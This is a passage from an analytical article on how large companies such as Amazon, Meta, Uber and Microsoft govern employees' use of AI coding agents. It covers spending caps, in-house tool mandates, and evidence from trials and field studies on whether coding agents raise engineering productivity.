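AI developers commonly forbid customers to use their output to train competing models, and they can enforce the rule by withdrawing access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, according to The Star. Using an outside agent is therefore riskier for a company that builds its own models. One Meta engineer had suggested to Orosz that managers wanted the leaderboard because heavy AI use would generate training data for Meta's next coding model. The June limits cast doubt on that theory because they restricted an important part of any such plan.

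Maher Saba, Meta's vice president for applied AI engineering, then asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with its in-house agent, MetaCode, and to correct the agent's mistakes. The Information reported in August that Meta had already used this feedback to improve one model, Muse Spark 1.1, and planned to train the next one on the corrections.

Amazon also wanted its engineers' feedback when it recommended Kiro, but Meta asked less of its engineers. They can make one change a week with MetaCode and do everything else in another tool. They may choose their easiest task for that change, though, and Meta would learn little from it.

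Meta now sells a coding agent too, called Muse Code. SiliconANGLE reports that customers can pay less than a tenth of the normal price if they let Meta see how they use it. The discount gives some idea of how much Meta values the kind of feedback it asks its own engineers for.

Meta moved in the same direction because of cost. A few months after employees competed to use the most tokens, Meta was limiting what they could spend on Anthropic and other providers, according to The Information. In October, Meta was still trying to reduce employees' use of Claude.

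### Companies that mainly buy coding agents

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. At that average rate, it would have spent three times its budget by the end of the year. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppali Naga, said the company was "back to the drawing board" after a rise in the use of AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

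Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month in tokens for each agentic coding tool, rather than choosing a cheaper agent for everyone. A spokesperson confirmed the limit in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limits are separate, so an engineer who reaches the one for Claude Code can still spend up to $1,500 on Cursor. Staff can follow their spending on an internal dashboard.

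This is a generous allowance. At the current price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 100-step task costs about $2 with caching, so $1,500 pays for roughly 750 tasks, or about 36 every working day. Models cost more in June, and an engineer who always chose the most expensive one would have reached the limit much sooner. But the cap seems meant to catch extreme use and agents stuck in loops more than to limit ordinary work.

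Other companies have set lower limits, some of which were easy to exceed:

| Company | Reported limit for each person | Approximate monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each tool | $3,000 with two tools |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $870 |
| Salesforce, until April 2026 | $250 a month for Claude Code and $170 for Cursor | $420 |

The Information's *Tesla Limits Engineer AI Spending, Microsoft to Cut 4,800 Jobs* (2026) describes Tesla's caps on AI spending as strict, whereas Orosz found that an engineer at Salesforce could exceed the limit by pressing a button and that some departments had removed it. Salesforce also showed staff a minimum they were expected to spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some engineers met it by asking the tools for programs they didn't intend to use, much as some Amazon employees had raised their token counts.

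Shopify instead looks for sudden increases in spending. If one person's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off access, and the engineer can restore it after confirming that the spending was deliberate. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told Orosz that these "circuit breakers" had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems. A daily check can stop a runaway agent on its first night, whereas an agent with a monthly allowance of $1,500 could spend it all before anyone noticed. If these controls covered only engineers' own use, neither would have stopped Amazon's automated $1.8 million data job.

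A change in billing helps explain why so many companies acted within a few months. According to 404 Media, AI providers were moving business customers from flat fees to charges based on use. Under a flat fee, it makes sense for employers to encourage staff to use AI as much as possible because extra use costs nothing, but when employers pay by the token, extra use raises the bill.

404 Media obtained leaked messages, emails and dashboards from half a dozen companies. At one, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Some companies cut off particular models or pleaded with staff to use weaker ones, and Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. AT&T also began limiting some employees' access to Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and Walmart capped the use of AI coding tools, The Information reported.

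A company can limit spending on coding agents and still find them useful. Uber, for example, kept both Claude Code and Cursor. A company may set limits to avoid paying for waste, such as an agent that runs all night without producing anything useful.

### How common are the main agents?

More than 99% of Spotify's engineers use AI coding tools every week, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, compared with Amazon's target of 80%. Spotify presented its figure at an event for Claude developers, and vendors tend to invite their most enthusiastic customers, so it is better evidence that such high adoption is possible than that it is usual. The figure also counts all AI coding tools together and, like Amazon's adoption figures, doesn't show how much each engineer uses them.

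Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that an early 2026 survey by Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, found Claude Code was the most popular AI tool for developers among its respondents. Readers who answer a software engineering newsletter's survey are probably keener on new tools than most engineers. They also work at companies of every size, and a bank may need months to adopt a tool that a startup can adopt in an afternoon. The ranking is therefore a better guide to what engineers like than to what large companies provide.

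Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people found that developers' trust in AI was falling, although they remained "willing but reluctant" to use it. With a sample that large, a few unusual replies are unlikely to explain the result, but the people who chose to answer may still differ from other developers. Developers can trust AI less and still prefer Claude Code to other agents, while checking everything it writes.

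Neither result measures how many engineers at large companies use more than one agent, but the practice is common enough for employers to plan for it. Uber sets a separate limit for each tool, and Salesforce had separate spending targets for Claude Code and Cursor. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared Claude Code with Copilot CLI, they had to exclude people who used both. A startup founder told Bloomberg that many engineers in Silicon Valley switch between Claude Code and Codex to see which gives the better result.

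Microsoft's records show more about how engineers choose, because they cover everyone who could have adopted a tool, not only those who did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers who had no access to Claude Code and recorded when each first opened Copilot CLI. The strongest predictor was whether colleagues already used it. When more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than when none had. With that increase, a 5% chance would become about 14%.

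Engineers whose direct manager used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it. Seniority and length of service mattered much less. The researchers caution that similar people tend to work together, so colleagues may start using a tool at the same time without influencing one another.

Engineers who had often used Copilot in a code editor were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar tool. If the same is true at Amazon, many Kiro users will have tried Claude Code after May and some will have returned to Kiro, even if they thought Claude Code was slightly better. Amazon's clearance rule may also have reduced the use of Claude Code on teams it didn't hold back, because they saw fewer colleagues using it.

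### What drove the decisions?

Most of these decisions had more than one motive. The table puts each under the one that the evidence supports best:

| Main driver | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Quality | Google opens Claude Opus 5 to all engineers |
| Cost | Uber, Tesla and Walmart set caps; Adobe ends unlimited Claude; Meta limits spending on outside AI |
| Security or contracts | Google restricts outside agents; Meta limits Claude Code and Codex in one division |
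| In-house product | Amazon recommends Kiro; Microsoft moves engineers to Copilot CLI; Meta asks for weekly changes with MetaCode |

The companies that steered engineers towards a particular harness were those that sell agents, and Amazon's November memo fits that pattern. Companies that mainly buy agents instead limited how much their staff could spend, and sometimes which models they could use. The least certain entries are Google's restriction, which also protected Gemini and Antigravity, and Microsoft's move to Copilot CLI, where cost may have mattered as much as the product.

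Amazon was also typical in restricting Claude Code while it owned part of Anthropic. Google restricted it too, although it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and in 2026 announced plans to invest up to $40 billion more. Microsoft, another investor, ended most of its engineers' licences. These cases suggest that financial ties to Anthropic were not enough to make a company give its staff Claude Code early.

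Microsoft is the closest match to Amazon. Like Amazon, it sells cloud computing, offers Claude to its cloud customers, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and makes a coding agent that runs on other companies' models. Yet it took Claude Code away from most of its engineers in the same season that Amazon gave it to everyone, so being both a seller and an investor can't explain Amazon's decision by itself. One difference is that Microsoft held direct licences for Claude Code, while Amazon ran the tool on its own cloud and could present its employees' use as an endorsement of what AWS sells.

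Amazon had less to gain than Google or Meta from keeping engineers on an in-house tool. When a Meta engineer corrects MetaCode, Meta can use the correction to train its own model. Feedback from Amazon's engineers could improve Kiro's harness, but not the Claude models it mostly ran on. That made Kiro's exclusive position harder to justify inside the company.

Amazon was unusual among the four companies with agents of their own in giving all corporate staff two competitors' harnesses in May. Google allowed a competitor's model but not a competitor's harness, and Microsoft and Meta were cutting back. Uber, which had none of Amazon's commercial interests, had allowed outside agents because it needed to buy them from somebody. Uber and Salesforce also paid for Cursor, which no published account of Amazon's rollout mentions. Amazon may have had a security objection to Cursor, but unlike a company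 that only buys tools, it also had a commercial reason to favour those that run on its own cloud.

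## Do coding agents make engineers at large companies more productive?

Coding agents probably help engineers at large companies finish more changes. At Microsoft, engineers who adopted a coding agent merged about 24% more pull requests in early 2026. The gain in released software looks smaller, and no published study appears to compare Claude Code, Codex and Kiro on the same work inside a company. The research therefore supports the engineers who told Amazon that a good agent raises output, but it provides little evidence about their claim that Claude Code would raise it more than Kiro.

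### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which people or tasks get the tool, so keen engineers and easy jobs don't all end up in the AI group.

In the best-known early study, GitHub's own researchers asked 95 developers to build a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, found that this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered, although it came from a single two-hour exercise.

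*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined trials covering 4,867 developers doing real work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset got an assistant that only suggested code as they typed, and they completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The assistant was an older kind of tool than Claude Code and Codex.

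The nonprofit research organisation METR (2026) has reported on two trials it ran. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save time, according to Fortune, but tasks took them 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. The results were quite different:

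| Developers | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks the real time saving was probably larger than it measured, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers didn't take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

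*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The tasks that developers held back from the experiment were presumably of that kind.

Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so their recorded hours are hard to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now about a year and a half old, so it isn't a finding about current agents.

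### Studies of engineers at work

Field studies cover far more people, but engineers choose for themselves whether to use the tool, and the researchers have to correct for that.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either one. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24.0% more than estimated, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found a change of -1.1%, close to the zero expected if the method works.

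The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that the benefit of Cursor in open-source projects was gone by the third month. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to older AI tools.

Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more. The researchers treat this pattern only as an association. A week full of small, simple jobs produces both more agent use and more pull requests, so the figures don't show that everyone should use an agent every day.

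Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened further along. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, since people in the same year might have been using AI unseen. Five to seven months after developers adopted an agent that works alongside them, they were changing 741% more lines of code. They opened 65% more pull requests but published only 20% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. The gap appeared for each tool:

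| Agent | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +981% | +199% | +146% | +29% |
| Codex | +793% | +94% | +62% | +0.2% |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | +471% | +43% | +21% | +1.3% |

These figures probably overstate the effect at Amazon. They average each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time engineer. Commits rose by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, which is probably a better estimate for people who program for a living. Commits also rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, so part of the increase may come from people taking up new tools when they are about to be busy. The data cover only public projects, not the internal software that most of Amazon's engineers work on.

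### Review as a bottleneck

Suppose a change to the online shop takes 10 hours, 3 to write and 7 to review, test and release. Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president for agentic AI, estimated in SiliconANGLE (2025) that developers spend 20% to 30% of their time writing code, so this example uses the upper end of his range. If an agent raises writing speed by 50% and the other work stays the same, the 3 hours become 2 and the whole change takes 9. The engineer saves 10% of the time and can finish 11% more changes in the same time.

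If writing takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the change would still take 7 hours and output would rise by 43%. If the agent's version is longer and takes one more hour to review, the saving from faster writing disappears.

Microsoft's 24% is more than twice the gain in this example. With the same split of time, writing would have to become 2.8 times as fast to produce a 24% gain. That is possible, but agents probably save some of the other 7 hours too, because they also write tests, trace faults and draft documentation. Some of the gain may also come from engineers dividing their work into smaller pull requests.

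Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. With their estimate, when one stage multiplies its output by *A* and people do no more work at the next, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

1/∛(*θ*/*A*³ + 1 − *θ*)

where *θ* measures how strongly that stage depends on the one before. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, three times as much code yields 24% more output. An unlimited amount of code yields 26%. Nearly all the benefit has arrived by the time code triples, and after that only faster review helps. Demirer's advice to companies, in an article from MIT Sloan, is to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

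Data from companies fit this account. Dubach reports that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and standard measures of delivery did not change. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, the share of software builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. AWS's Sivasubramanian wrote in a June 2026 post, as copied by HKU SPACE, that commits were surging but features shipped to customers had not kept pace.

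Code that nobody fully understands is also harder to review. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study, found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. That harm matters much more in production than in a prototype, because somebody has to repair the code quickly when it fails, as some of Amazon's did in March. The output figures above don't account for later repair work, since they count a merged pull request the same whether it runs for five years or someone rewrites it in a month.

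### Why the results differ

Better models explain part of the change since early 2025. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These developers' gain declined and then levelled off during the summer and autumn, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because the group stayed the same, an influx of more enthusiastic users can't explain the rise. The timing suggests that the new model caused most of it, though the developers may also have become more skilled.

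Familiarity with the code matters too. METR's first participants knew their projects well, and an engineer who already knows where a bug is has little use for an agent that searches for it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies that found effects depended strongly on the type of task, the developer's experience and knowledge of the codebase. It also notes that junior developers got most of the benefit in the trials of code completion. That pattern may be out of date, because at Microsoft both the most junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers, and people with over 15 years at the company gained more than those with 5 to 15.

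The choice of tasks can bias results in either direction. METR's second trial missed tasks that suited AI, which makes agents look less useful. In ordinary work, engineers can seek out such tasks, which makes agents look more useful even if the tasks weren't worth doing before.

In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important to the project.

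Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

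Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether customers benefited. From mid-2025, new apps multiplied in several of the marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise. A company such as Amazon could have the same problem internally if employees build many new tools that few of their colleagues use.

### Amazon's pilots

Amazon's own figures are far higher than any of these. AWS reports that the median pilot team in Amazon's retail business released 4.5 times as many features per sprint (a short working period) as before. That is a 350% increase, compared with a 24% increase in pull requests at Microsoft.

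Some of the difference may be real, because the pilot teams reorganised their work around agents. More than 50 teams took part, and the 25 that adopted new practices along with new tools did better than those that only added AI. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* stresses that Amazon did not handpick the engineers. But Cochran, who piloted similar methods with about 15 Amazon teams, said those teams came from organisations that wanted to take part, and willing teams can differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing a team with its own past also credits AI with every other improvement since then, including clearer requirements and faster tests.

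In a 10-day sprint at Prime Video, six engineers made 556 commits against a baseline of 96, or 5.8 times as many. They sat in one room, had few meetings and no on-call duty, and worked on nothing else. A senior engineer had also spent three weeks preparing their tasks. Counting those 15 working days raises the total from 60 engineer-days to 75 and reduces the gain to about 4.6 times.

The team attributed its results to three 1.5-fold gains: faster routine work, uninterrupted focus and instant access to expert knowledge. Together, these make only a 3.4-fold gain, and six engineers could get the uninterrupted focus without AI. A second team with the same preparation and a quiet room, but no agents, would have shown how much the agents contributed.

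The sprint also cut the estimate for the whole project from 90 weeks to 24, but the 24-week figure was still a forecast. In *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, a talk about AWS's experience, Liguori (2026) warns that commits, revised estimates and deployments are different outcomes. Liguori also found that faster coding moved the bottleneck to review and decisions.

### The emulator, the one-week model and the 100,000 lines

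Amazon's most impressive example is the AWS Emulator, which it released on November 11, 2026. It imitates AWS services on a developer's computer, so people can test software without the real cloud. Agents wrote all the code and the team reviewed none of it, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026).

As a weekend experiment, Goldberg, an engineer at Amazon, asked Kiro to write tests, correct them until they passed against the real AWS, and then build an imitation of AWS that passed the same tests. After 15 minutes, Kiro had built a passable version of one service, a message queue. By Monday it had built a version of the rest that had obvious gaps but was good enough for Goldberg's team to start using.

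The emulator shows that agents can get past the review bottleneck when a machine can check their answers. AWS publishes formal descriptions of its services, and sending requests to the real cloud shows how each one should respond. Most software, including the online shop, has no such reference. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a customer who removes a discount code may enter it again, and then check that the agent understood.

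Goldberg writes that a product fit for customers "still requires serious engineering effort". For the emulator, that effort went into building guardrails for the agents. The account lacks a comparison with a conventional team building an emulator of the same quality. Such a comparison would have to include the engineers' time on those guardrails and the bill for thousands of agents.

*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Velocity Labs, a team inside AWS, took an open-source AI model from idea to publication in less than a week. This is evidence of how quickly a team can work, but not of how much labour the work takes. Twenty people working for five days use 100 days of labour, the same as four people working for five weeks. To estimate what the agents added, Amazon would need to compare this release with a similar one by a similar team that worked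 without agents and had the same freedom from ordinary approvals. It would also need to count the projects that such teams started and dropped.

Beth Galetti runs human resources at Amazon and began her career as a software developer. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (2026), she says she has written more than 100,000 lines of code with AI since returning to programming. One of her programs was an app for entering a staff competition, which she built with Kiro on a flight to Seattle.

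Her experience suggests that agents let people build software who otherwise wouldn't, a benefit that studies of full-time engineers miss. The number of lines is almost no further evidence of this benefit, since a shorter program that does the same job is usually better. Developers on GitHub changed 741% more lines but made only 20% more releases, and Amazon warned in its October guideline against judging engineers by counts of code changes.

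Galetti's best evidence is a colleague's app, which replaced a manual process of nearly four hours with a one-second check and saves tens of thousands of hours a year. To save 20,000 hours a year, it would have to replace the process about 5,000 times. An engineer could have written an equally fast check without AI, so the agent's contribution depends on how long the idea would otherwise have waited for an engineer and whether anyone would have approved it. Amazon would also have to subtract the time lost to errors and the time spent maintaining the app after its creator changes jobs.

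### Did engineers lose output by being kept on Kiro?

An Amazon engineer without clearance for Claude Code still had Kiro, usually with a Claude model behind it. Any loss in productivity was therefore the difference between two agents, which even a perfect estimate of what agents add would not measure. That difference could be a small fraction of Microsoft's 24%, or engineers could have been more productive with Kiro.

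The two studies that compare Claude Code with an agent from GitHub rank them differently. Among developers on public GitHub projects, commits rose by 199% with Claude Code and 43% with Copilot's agent. Inside Microsoft, Copilot CLI was associated with a larger gain in merged pull requests than Claude Code was. The first study covered Copilot's agent in the code editor, and the second covered its command-line version. Different people also chose each tool. Demirer and colleagues suspect that Claude Code attracted more sophisticated programmers, and Copilot CLI may have been better adapted to Microsoft's way of working.

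Amazon could have made the same argument for Kiro, because its staff could adapt the tool to internal systems. But nobody has published evidence that this made Kiro better than Claude Code at Amazon. The engineers' claim of lost output is plausible but unproven, as is Amazon's claim that committing to Kiro was the best way to make them faster.

Amazon reportedly has 100,000 developers, enough to test how different coding agents affect productivity. It could randomly assign each volunteer to Claude Code, Codex or Kiro, then measure how many of their changes were still in use months later, along with incidents, reviewers' hours and token costs. If engineers' output over three months has a standard deviation of 60% of the average, then by the usual formula the trial would need about 2,260 engineers per tool, or about 6,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference between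 tools. For a 10% difference, it would need about 565 per tool.

The best time for Amazon to test whether coding agents make its engineers more productive was in the months before May 2026, when most of them did not yet have Claude Code for production work. Amazon could have granted the special clearance by lottery to half the teams that wanted it and compared them with the other half.
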